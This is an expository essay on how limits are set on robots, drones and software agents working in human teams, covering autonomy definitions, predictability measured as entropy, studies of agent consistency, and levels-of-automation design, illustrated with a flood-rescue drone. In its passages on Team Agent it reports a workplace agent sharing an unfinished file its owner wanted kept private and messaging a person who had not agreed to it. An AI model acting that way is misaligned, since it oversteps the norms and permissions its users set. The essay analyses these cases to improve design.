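# Setting the limits of a machine teammate's autonomy: norms, organisation and situation

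## What bounded autonomy is and what a machine teammate is

A machine teammate is a robot, drone or software agent that works with people towards a shared goal, depends on them as they depend on it, and makes some decisions itself. Its autonomy is bounded, which means it may choose its own actions only within limits set by the team's norms, the organisation's rules and the situation. Armed forces, hospitals, airlines and offices use or test such machines, and in each somebody has to decide what the machine may do unprompted and what it must leave to people.

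Engineers, psychologists and military planners use "autonomy" and "team" in different senses. As a result, some of their disagreements about how much freedom a machine should have are about what these words mean.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine doing a fixed, narrow task under conditions that someone chose in advance. Autonomy is a machine's capacity and permission to choose its own actions without a person directing each step. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, illustrates the difference with a pilot. The pilot sets a heading and altitude on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, even though a failure could be fatal. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily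 check, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed.

The line between automation and autonomy is less sharp than the illustration suggests. Some automated systems adjust themselves, for example by monitoring an operator's body for signs of overload and taking over a task when those signs cross a threshold. Lyons and colleagues still count this as automation, because a designer or operator fixed the threshold and the response beforehand, and the system has no authority to decide under which conditions it operates. They also concede that every machine runs on algorithms, so the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". On their account, people can work with automation by knowing its settings, but with an autonomous machine they also have to reason about its goals and abilities, and it helps if the machine shows them. In one experiment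 in the review, people complied twice as often with a program's proposals to re-route an uncrewed aircraft once they could see the reasons for the new route.

What a machine can do may differ from what it is permitted to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that performs well on capability tests but has little autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) goes further and treats autonomy as a feature of the relationship between people and a machine. People grant it as a privilege, either because testing and experience have shown that the machine can cope or because it works somewhere they cannot control it. This view seems too strong if taken strictly, since permission is of little use to a machine that lacks the abilities to act on it. But it does explain why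 two rescue services can give identical drones very different amounts of autonomy.

### What makes a machine a teammate

A warehouse cart that chooses its own goals and steers around the staff is highly autonomous, and it is nobody's teammate. Lyons and colleagues hold that a team of people and machines needs five elements, which they take largely from research on human teams:

- **Agency.** The machine has the ability and the authority to act when action is necessary.
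- **Communication.** It passes on the right content at the right time, which includes judging when to interrupt.
- **Shared intent.** Its teammates know which part of the common goal it is about to pursue. Robots that fail to signal this cause delays when they hand objects to people.
- **Shared mental models.** People and machine hold compatible pictures of the task, the equipment, one another's strengths and the division of labour. They need not share every piece of information. If they did, there would be little reason to have separate teammates.
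- **Interdependence.** Each needs the other's work to finish its own, as when a person and a robot push a heavy box together.

The list does not include human-likeness. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws strong social responses from people but has little autonomy and no joint work to do.

There is little direct evidence on how well the five elements apply to machines. When researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered intelligent, about a third called theirs a teammate, and their reasons matched the elements fairly well. In a later study, people who read fictional stories about machines reported more commitment to a machine when it seemed interdependent, communicative and focused on the team. Both studies measured what people think of machines rather than team performance. An experiment with a simulated uncrewed aircraft did measure performance. Teams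 in which a software agent took one of the three crew roles did as well as all-human teams of novices but worse than teams with an expert member. Good human teams characteristically volunteer information to one another, and the teams with the agent did this less.

Many researchers think "teammate" is the wrong word. Critics have argued since at least 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams will therefore distrust and reject them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book on human-centred AI, that human teammates "are very different from computers", and he proposes the term "tele-bots" for devices under human control. According to the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), Shneiderman also holds that talk of teammates spreads agency over the group and makes responsibility ambiguous,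 while talk of "supertools" keeps both with a person. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan adds in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment and expect them to take on responsibility that they cannot carry.

Research gives the critics some support. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by team structure. In the largest group, of 18 experiments, an AI typically made a recommendation and the decision was left to a person who could have done the whole task alone. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such an AI is more than a tool. In another seven experiments, people and machines had interchangeable roles, although a leading definition of a human-AI team requires each side to bring something the other lacks. Applying that definition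 strictly would exclude both groups, which make up 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46 per cent.

The word "tool" has problems too. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, a software agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their chats and documents. Team Agent filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and created documents without waiting for a request. It also messaged people privately about their tone. A person who uses a tool starts the action, sets its boundary and answers for the result, which does not describe these teams' experience well. "Teammate" did not fit either. One of the 17 people interviewed said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Qadri and colleagues instead use the term "non-human organizational actor" for an entity that can act within an organisation but has nothing at stake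 in its relationships there and no feel for unwritten rules. Their study covers one agent in one company, and the agent's developers are among its authors, although the developers saw only the final insights and anonymised quotations.

The word "teammate" is defensible if it claims very little. Here, a machine teammate shares a goal with people, stands in mutual dependence with them and makes some decisions. It need not have feelings or equal standing, and it cannot take the blame. An image classifier that suggests a label for a person to accept or reject does not qualify. This narrow definition is compatible with most of what Shneiderman wants, since his essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, welcomes ever more automation provided that human control grows with it. The term still carries some risk because it changes how people behave. *Foundational concepts in person-machine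 teaming* describes an experiment in which some participants worked with an autonomous system as a teammate and others directed it as a tool. Those with a "teammate" sent significantly more messages about the task. The extra messages are useful if the machine can use them, but otherwise the term is misleading.

### From full autonomy to bounded autonomy

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with technology, also offers a much stricter idea of autonomy, which David Kaber proposed in 2018. Schraagen builds on it in *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a 2024 book on military AI. Kaber divides autonomy into three facets. Viability is an agent's capacity to maintain the basic functions it needs to survive in its surroundings. Independence is its capacity to perform without help from other agents. Self-governance is its freedom to define goals and work out a strategy for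 reaching them. An agent counts as autonomous in a given context only if it scores high on all three. Kaber recognises no levels of autonomy and regards "semi-autonomous" as a misnomer.

A ship's close-in weapon system shows how demanding Kaber's test of autonomy is. It is an automatic gun that detects and fires at incoming threats once a person has switched it on. The gun is viable at sea because it is hardened against the conditions there, and it needs no help within its defined context. But it cannot learn, strategise or influence the mission's goals, so under Kaber's test it counts as automation. Kaber concluded that no autonomous system existed outside known and static environments. Machines have changed since 2018, and workplace agents of the sort Qadri and colleagues describe now break a broad objective into steps and carry them out. But people still supply the objective, so these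 agents would also fail the test.

Schraagen finds such a definition defensible in theory but nearly useless in practice, because no current weapon system meets it and any system that did would be too unpredictable for a commander to accept. Yet calling all current systems "automated" hides differences in how much they decide for themselves. Schraagen looks for a solution in the work of Herbert Simon, who faced a similar problem with human rationality.

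Economists' standard theory of choice described an ideal decision-maker who has a fixed set of options, knows the probability of each outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up). Simon pointed out that the mind's capacity is far too small for the problems people face, so they build a simplified model of their situation and act rationally with respect to that model. He therefore relaxed the theory's assumptions one at a time. In his account, people search for options instead of starting with a full list, estimate probabilities or find strategies that don't need them, and settle for an option that is good enough. Simon called this way of choosing, which is still rational but falls well short of the ideal, bounded rationality.

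Schraagen gives Kaber's framework the role that the economists' ideal played for Simon, and relaxes each facet in turn.

| Facet | Full autonomy (Kaber) | Bounded autonomy (Schraagen) |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | Keeps up its basic functions in its environment | Keeps up a limited set of functions, for a shorter time |
| Independence | Performs without help from other agents | Depends on parameters that people set beforehand and on the constraints of mission and task |
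| Self-governance | Defines its own goals and strategy | Acts in line with the mission's goals, using knowledge from controlled training and a continuously updated model of its surroundings |

A boundedly autonomous system has very little capacity for autonomy compared with the variety of environments it would have to adapt to. It compensates by relying on a simplified model of the world and acts autonomously only with respect to that model.

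Schraagen calls what a system may do for itself after activation *platform autonomy*. For a weapon, this is selecting and engaging targets. *Mission autonomy* is deciding what the system should do and within which constraints, and it belongs to people. In Schraagen's account, a commander orders a task, software may help draft a plan, and the commander adjusts or approves the plan before it goes to the robot or drone with its conditions and constraints. The commander rarely sets the limits alone. Planning a military strike can involve hundreds of people, and the machine's designers and testers have set their own limits long before.

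"Mission autonomy" is an awkward name for something that people have, and Schraagen uses the term inconsistently. At one point the chapter attributes to a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target of a given type, a mission autonomy that lets it engage a wider range of targets than a guided missile can. There the term means the latitude that people have given the machine, but the argument depends on mission autonomy as something that people have.

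The analogy with Simon is also looser than it looks. Simon's limits are limits of ability. Schraagen's include those, since the machine's model of the world is simplified, but they also include limits that people impose on purpose. A better model of the world loosens the limits of ability but doesn't change a commander's orders. Anyone who confuses the two kinds of limit may assume that a more capable machine should automatically have more freedom, when somebody has to decide that separately.

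A more obvious complaint is that if every system has bounds, "bounded autonomy" seems to distinguish nothing, since it covers a guided missile, the ship's gun and Team Agent alike. Schraagen accepts this. The chapter's thesis is that absolute autonomy does not exist and that systems differ only by degree. Schraagen would therefore compare how people set the bounds in each case instead of sorting machines into autonomous and non-autonomous. This approach follows safety engineering, in which it is a mistake to blame a nurse for a medication error if the organisation of the work made the error likely. Similarly, looking only at what a weapon does after launch leaves out most of the decisions that shaped its behaviour.

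The concept fails as a classification, though it was not meant as one. It is useful because it directs attention to who set a limit, when, and on what evidence. But it optimistically assumes that limits set beforehand will hold afterwards. Schraagen argues that if a machine strays outside them, its testers should have found the fault, yet the same chapter warns that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use. Limits can also fail without any fault in the machine. Team Agent's designers let each team list the people whom the agent could message privately, and meant the list to include only those who had agreed. One participant who did not know about this limit received such messages anyway and complained: "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it."

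### Where the limits come from

Most of the limits on a machine teammate come from the norms of the team, the rules of the organisation and the situation. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an experimental study of office work with a simulated robot, uses a similar definition. Under that definition, an AI cannot change the overall goal of the task, and its autonomy is limited by the permissions and obligations that people give it and by the constraints of the environment and the task.

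Norms are what team members expect of one another, written or not. One of Team Agent's users told colleagues in a chat that a poster was coming along well, and the agent promptly posted a link to it. The agent had permission to open the file because it was in a folder the whole team shared, but the poster was unfinished and its maker didn't want anyone to see it yet.

Organisational rules determine who does which work, who may give orders and who is responsible for the outcome. Team Agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although fixing them was not an executive's job. Organisations also set their teams' goals. Lyons and colleagues conclude that a machine teammate should weigh only the immediate goals of its own task, within the larger goals the organisation has already chosen.

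The situation covers place, weather, time, communications and the task. The ship's gun engages anything that matches the angle of approach and speed its operators have entered, including friendly craft. Crews keep it for last-resort self-defence, when the risk is worth taking. The same settings would endanger friendly aircraft if any were close by.

These limits sometimes conflict. In the poster case, the folder's settings allowed something that the team's norms ruled out. A machine that checks only its access rights will get such cases wrong.

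Suppose a river has flooded a town, and a rescue coordinator at a command post has several boat crews and one search drone. The coordinator decides which districts to search and in what order, and tells the drone what it may not do. This is mission autonomy in Schraagen's sense. Once in the air, the drone has platform autonomy. It picks its own route over the streets, chooses which warm shapes on a roof to check more closely, and reports what it finds. Neither can do the job alone, because the coordinator cannot see the streets and the drone cannot pull anyone out of the water. (Hughes and Habli describe a similar team in a laboratory, in which a drone searched for hostages and a person chose how much of the flying to leave to it.) The boat crews expect the drone to mark a doubtful sighting as doubtful, which is a norm. The rescue service's rules allow only the coordinator to send the drone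 to another district, even if a crew radios to ask for it. The service has approved the drone to fly only over the flooded districts, in winds below a set speed and with a working radio link.

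## Why the limits should make the machine predictable to its teammates

The rescue drone's wind limit protects the drone, and the rule that only the coordinator may redirect it determines who is accountable if a district goes unsearched. Both limits also help a boat crew work out where the drone will be in ten minutes. The argument for setting limits with this benefit in mind is that people who work together must plan around one another, a machine with more latitude has more possible next moves, and rules that the whole team knows remove some of those moves. If these premises hold, shared limits make the machine easier to work with.

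The premise about planning is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument needs qualifying, because a machine with a lot of freedom can still be easy to predict, and a badly chosen rule can make a machine less predictable.

### Joint work and the Basic Compact

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) says that people working jointly must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another's actions, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. Prediction matters because in closely linked work people can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what the others will do. A boat crew that expects the drone to check the north side of a street can take the south side, but if it has no idea which side the drone will take, it has to wait, radio the coordinator or search both.

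Klein and colleagues call the agreement to work together the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, though a team can write parts of it down as a working agreement. Those who enter it agree to align their goals to some extent, which often means putting off an aim of their own. They also agree to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before they drop out. In the paper's example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break the rules of the road, and switches on the hazard lights to warn others that the car is no longer predictable. Similarly, the drone would send a message that it is leaving a street half searched because its battery is low, so that the crews do not go on relying on its search.

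In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into such a compact, though they expected that some might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does. Current software agents handle language far better than that comparison suggests, but they still have nothing at stake in the relationship, as Qadri and colleagues found with Team Agent. This seems less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the drone's designers can make sure it sends the warning the crews need, whether or not it is committed to anything.

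The paper's ten challenges describe what a machine teammate would have to do. It must keep to the compact, model what its partners are doing, be predictable, accept direction, show its status and intentions, read other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention and limit the effort of coordinating. An airliner's autopilot can fall short on several of these at once. It can compensate for ice on one wing without showing the crew that anything is wrong. The pilots find out when it nears the limit of what it can correct, and they may then take over late and unprepared. The autopilot has behaved as its designers expected, but the pilots could not foresee when it would stop compensating.

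### Law, custom and manners

An argument for the other two premises comes from the study of societies. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues studied how animals and people keep order, hoping to find methods that would work for software agents and robots. (Feltovich and Bradshaw also co-wrote the paper on the ten challenges, so the two works do not support the premises independently.) They draw on the biologist W. J. Smith, who reports that some male birds remember their neighbours' songs and where each neighbour belongs. Re-establishing a boundary with a known neighbour takes a bird much less effort than working one out with a stranger.

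People have a far wider range of behaviour than birds, and biology determines less of it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz concluded that human culture is best understood as a set of control mechanisms, such as plans, recipes, rules and instructions, without which behaviour would be chaotic. Feltovich and colleagues infer that more autonomous agents need more regulation, in more varied forms. They illustrate this variety with the legal philosopher Paul Wohlmuth's example of a car taking a bend. Physics limits the car's speed, painted lines mark the lanes, custom determines which side to drive on, signs advise slowing down, and the police and courts enforce the traffic code. Together, these constraints let two strangers pass each other at speed with a metre or two between them.

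Feltovich and colleagues also state the idea more formally. The actions available to a machine are those that are possible in its present situation and that its authorities permit. Tightening the permissions shrinks this set.

Restricting a machine to a few actions is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it predictable. A drone that may take any route but always takes the shortest is easy for anyone with the same map to predict. Experience can also replace rules. Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled teams learn to predict one another by working together for a long time, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the missing experience.

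Working with a machine teammate can be like working with staff who keep changing. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that a software agent's behaviour can change between jobs when somebody updates its model, alters its instructions or gives it new tools, and that its users may not notice. A crew that spent a month learning a drone's habits could find that knowledge useless after a software update, but could still rely on any rule the update left in place. Lou and colleagues' argument is conceptual and offers no data, but it supports explicit limits better than the analogy with birds does. Birds and drivers keep to conventions partly because they suffer when they don't, and a drone has no such incentive.

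### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic properties that designers should build into a machine from the beginning. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need. Later writers on human-agent teams list predictability separately, as the property that lets others rely on the machine when planning their own actions. Listing it separately is useful because each property can partly make up for a lack of another.

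If a crew can follow the drone on a screen and the coordinator can redirect it within seconds, its next move can be fairly uncertain without much harm. If the radio link fails, nobody can see the drone or call it back, and the crews can rely only on what they expect it to do. So a machine that will often be out of contact needs tighter and better-known limits than one under constant supervision. The same reasoning applies to office software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable working alone.

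Watching and redirecting a machine take time and attention. One coordinator can follow one drone on a screen but probably not ten. People also can't redirect a move that is over before they can react. And seeing the machine's reasons may change people's behaviour without improving the result. In the re-routing experiment that Lyons and colleagues review, people complied more when they saw the reasons, but this was good only if the machine's proposals were good.

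Some rules make a machine easier to predict without restricting where it can go. Feltovich and colleagues worked on rules for a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts. One proposed rule barred the robot from moving more than a set distance until it had signalled its intention for several seconds. The robot could still go anywhere, but a nearby astronaut would have time to get out of the way.

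### Putting a number on uncertainty

Information theory has a measure for how uncertain a teammate is about the machine's next move. If each possible move *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

and its unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose the drone has just finished a street. It could start on any of four neighbouring streets, return to a roof to check a doubtful sighting, climb for a wider view, hover to relay a crew's radio signal, or fly home to recharge. If a boat crew considers all eight moves equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Now suppose the rescue service rules that the drone must take the streets in a fixed sequence, and may climb, relay or go home only when the coordinator tells it to. Without such an instruction, the drone can only go on to the next street or return to the roof. If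 these are equally likely, the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. If the crew also knows that the drone goes on nine times out of ten, it falls to about 0.47 bits.

The gain is larger for a crew that plans several moves ahead. Three moves can unfold in 512 ways if there are eight options at each step, but in only eight ways if there are two.

By this measure, a rule can also make the drone harder to predict. If the drone, before any rules, makes one move 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among seven others, the crew's uncertainty is only about 0.75 bits. If the service then forbids the usual move and the drone chooses evenly among the other seven, the uncertainty rises to 2.8 bits, even though the drone has fewer options. A rule helps prediction when it leaves the machine with a clear default, and the number of options it removes is a poor guide to whether it does so.

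The crew also has to know the rules correctly. If it has the 90 and the 10 per cent the wrong way round, its average surprise is 3 bits, the same as with no rules and eight equally likely moves. Feltovich and colleagues quote an everyday example from the design researcher Donald Norman. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, flashing the headlights means "I got here first" in Mexico and "please go ahead" in Britain. Either convention works well when both drivers share it, but it is dangerous for each to follow a different one.

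Entropy doesn't measure whether a move is safe. A drone that dives at the nearest boat every time it finishes a street has an entropy of zero. In the 90/10 case, entropy is 0.47 bits whether the rarer move is a second look at a roof or a landing on top of a crew. Entropy also depends on how finely someone divides behaviour into moves, since "search the next street" could count as one move or as fifty turns. It is therefore useful for comparing two sets of rules over the same list of moves, but not for grading the machine.

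### Adaptation and opponents

Probably the best-known objection to narrowing a machine's options comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller can keep outcomes acceptable only if it has at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. If the flood produces eight kinds of situation and each needs its own response, a drone with two responses will fail in most of them. Feltovich and colleagues accept a version of this point. They quote Smith's warning that conformity copes badly with novel events, and say that agents must not be rigid in ways that look naive. For example, a person sinking in quicksand and a person lifting one end of a heavy table may both call "help me", but throwing a rope helps only the person in the quicksand.

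A drone can have the variety that Ashby's law requires and still be predictable to its teammates, because the law requires variety across situations, while teammates need regularity within each one. If the drone has eight responses and a known rule ties each to one kind of situation, a teammate who knows the rule and can see the situation can predict the response exactly. Someone who cannot see the situation still faces up to 3 bits of uncertainty.

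This answer has two weak points. First, it assumes that teammates can see what the machine sees. A boat crew behind a row of houses often can't, so a sensible change of course will look arbitrary to them unless the drone reports the reason. Second, it assumes that someone thought of the situation beforehand. In new situations teammates have no rule to go by, and Klein and colleagues concede that making agents more adaptable might also make them less predictable. They add that operators may be reluctant to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. A team that expects many surprises should probably accept some loss of predictability and make up for it with closer contact.

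Armed forces have another reason to object to predictability, since a reconnaissance drone that flies the same route every dawn is easy to shoot down. A commander can keep the drone predictable to friendly units alone by picking one of eight routes at random each morning and telling only them. The enemy then faces 3 bits of uncertainty about the route, and friendly units face none. This depends on secure communications, and it fails when the drone swerves to escape an attack, because its own side didn't expect the swerve either. Weapons that keep learning in use make this harder still, since their new behaviour may surprise both sides.

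Even rivals do not always aim to be totally unpredictable. Smith found that animals often avoid fights by showing what they are about to do. He also found that real fighting is more likely between groups that do not know each other, partly because neither can predict how the other will react. A force may likewise want its opponent to know which line not to cross, while keeping the drone's position secret.

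### How consistently AI agents behave

Many newer machine teammates run on large language models, which often behave differently when given the same request twice. Researchers have measured this variation by running agents repeatedly on identical tasks, but consistency is only part of predictability. Feltovich and colleagues planned to test predictability by comparing what people expected an agent to do with what it did. The repeated-run studies involve no human partner who has to predict the agent's behaviour, so they show how much variation a teammate would have to cope with, but not how much worse the team would do as a result.

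The agents' actions vary as well as their results. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same input, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the details entered into them scored 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

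In Yagubyan's tasks, the differing details did no measurable harm, since an agent can word a search in several ways and still find the right email. Such details would matter much more to a drone's teammates. "Fly to a street and search it" is the same action whichever street the drone picks, but the crew needs to know which street it is.

Yagubyan also found that vague requests made the agents less consistent. Consistency in the details was 0.52 on tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 on clearly specified ones, a larger effect than switching models had. This is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that clearer bounds produce steadier behaviour, but the evidence is modest because only four tasks were vague, the models are now old, and a clear request is not the same as a limit on authority.

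In Yagubyan's data, 60 per cent of first divergences between runs came within the first two steps. Early divergence is serious because, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains, each step shapes the next, so a small early difference can change both the path and the final outcome. Since runs often diverge this early, an agent that announces its first steps gives its teammates an early warning.

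An agent's results can vary a good deal between runs even when its average is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding agent five times through the same test. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only in some runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agent set-ups five times each on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the set-up, between 18 and 46 per cent of the tasks moved between pass, partial success and failure. A coordinator who sends a drone to a particular street can therefore infer little from a steady average about how it will perform there.

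The newest models do better, at least on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. On this stricter measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2. Rabanser and colleagues had found only small gains in reliability up to mid-2026, so their findings may already be out of date. But Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools, and an agent has many more chances to make mistakes in a long job.

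*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and an erratic part, where its answers vary. The erratic part made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The models date from 2025, so the exact figures for current models will differ, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that is steady on short tasks will be steady on long ones.

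A limit on an erratic agent still helps if something outside the agent enforces it. Suppose the drone's flight controller rejects any command that would take the drone out of its district. The crew may not be able to guess which street the drone will go to next, but it knows the drone will stay in the district. Klein and colleagues similarly say that machine-readable policies make behaviour more predictable only for the actions they control.

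Consistency can also hide mistakes. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. Models were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time when they took no more than two different paths, and 41 to 65 per cent when they took four or more. Harder questions explain part of the gap, but agreement between runs is still a useful sign, though far from proof, that an answer is right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest of the four, 61 per cent of the errors came on questions where it had behaved consistently. (Some of these were correct answers that the automatic marking rejected over spelling.) A majority vote among three runs improved accuracy by two percentage points at most, since a vote cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

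Rabanser and colleagues build this into their measure of consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. They argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks are easier to manage than failures that could come anywhere. That is true if the people relying on the machine know which tasks those are. If the drone misses people under trees on every pass, crews who know this will search there themselves, but crews who don't will see the same clear report after each flight and grow more confident that nobody is there. Comparing flights would never reveal the fault, so somebody has to check the drone's reports against what is under the trees.

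## Dividing the work between people and machine

A team can hardly write rules for a machine until it has decided which parts of the work the machine will do. For example, if the drone misses people under trees, a boat crew has to search there, and someone has to give the crew that job before the flight.

Designers usually start by breaking the job into functions. In the flood search, these include choosing a district, flying over its streets, spotting warm shapes, judging whether a shape is a person who needs help, and getting that person into a boat. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding who does each of these. During and after the Second World War, researchers compared the general strengths of people and machines in order to assign each function to whichever would do it better. This approach works poorly when neither can do a function well alone. The drone might scan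 a roof faster than any crew but still mistake a large dog for a child.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
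| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Most of the steps are small, but the one from level 5 to level 6 changes what the machine does when a person doesn't answer. Suppose the drone proposes to leave a street while the coordinator is busy on the radio and doesn't reply. The drone would stay at level 5 but leave at level 6.

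*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) keeps the idea of levels but applies it separately to four stages of work. In the flood search, information acquisition is the drone filming a roof and discarding blank frames. Information analysis is labelling a warm shape as a possible person. Decision selection is picking a boat to send, and action implementation is the boat's trip. Each stage can have its own level, so hospital software might make a diagnosis entirely by itself while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided.

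The designer first picks a provisional level for each stage and considers its effects on the people involved. Parasuraman and colleagues' primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the machine is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the machine fits in with other systems.

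Automatic labelling of warm shapes would relieve the coordinator, who can't watch every second of video. But crews might stop looking for themselves, and the labels are unreliable under trees, so a cautious designer would have the software flag shapes and leave people to judge them. The choice of boat should be automated even less, because a boat sent to the wrong roof can't help anyone else for a while.

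The model is most useful for separating choices that a single level would merge. It helps less with weighing the criteria, because they have no common unit. A designer who expects a higher level to halve the workload but erode skill still has to decide which matters more.

### What a level leaves out

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that levels are a poor basis for design. One reason is that "autonomy" mixes two properties: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA let them. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so serious. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they use "over-trust" for giving a machine more freedom than its abilities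 justify. Both problems could receive the same middle score on a single scale, although they need opposite remedies.

Bradshaw and colleagues also cite a task force on autonomy from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy, which it had found irrelevant to real successes and failures. A mission consists of many functions that change and often run at the same time, and each may need its own division of labour. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it is often unclear which of two actions ranks higher, and that levels give little guidance to the engineers writing the software.

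Some of this criticism concerns misuse. The task force itself complained that people misread Sheridan's scale as steps of increasing difficulty. A designer avoids several of the problems by setting a level for each function separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues advise.

The objection that still holds concerns the substitution myth, Bradshaw and colleagues' term for the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The US Navy once hoped to sail large ships with smaller crews by making the machines more autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues think this shortsighted, because a team member who works well alone but can't coordinate with others is a burden in fast-moving work. Similarly, once the drone takes over scanning roofs, the coordinator has to check its reports, and the crews have to learn where it sees badly. A level for "scan roofs" doesn't record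 this new work.

### An interdependence analysis for the drone

Matthew Johnson, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, and his colleagues developed coactive design, a method that starts from this new work. Its main tool is the interdependence analysis table. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* explains the idea with sheet music. A pianist can play the same notes in a solo and in a duet, but in the duet the players also have to follow and influence each other. Designers of a machine teammate therefore have to support teamwork as well as the task.

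The analysis distinguishes hard dependencies, where the work cannot go ahead without someone else's contribution, from soft ones, where a contribution would only improve it. The designer lists the abilities each subtask requires and the alternative ways the team could do it. For each alternative, the designer rates whether the performer can do the subtask alone, can do it but not fully reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. The designer also rates whether a teammate's help is necessary, would improve reliability, would improve efficiency, or is impossible. The designer then uses these ratings to work out what the team members must be able to see, foresee and direct, since joint work depends on all three. A short version for the flood search might look like this.

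| Subtask | If the drone does it | If people do it | What people must see, foresee and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next district | Can contribute, but needs the coordinator's reports of missing people | The coordinator can do it alone, and the drone's record of searched streets makes the choice more reliable | The coordinator sees the searched streets and the battery charge, foresees how long a district will take, and can redirect the drone |
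| Fly over the streets | Can do it alone, and warnings about helicopters make it safer | The coordinator can steer by remote control, but needs the drone's camera and a radio link | Crews see the drone's position and foresee its next street, and the coordinator can stop it |
| Spot warm shapes | Can do it, but misses people under trees, so crews' observations improve reliability | Crews can do it slowly from boats, and the drone speeds them up | Crews see which places the drone viewed badly, foresee what it tends to miss, and can request a second pass |
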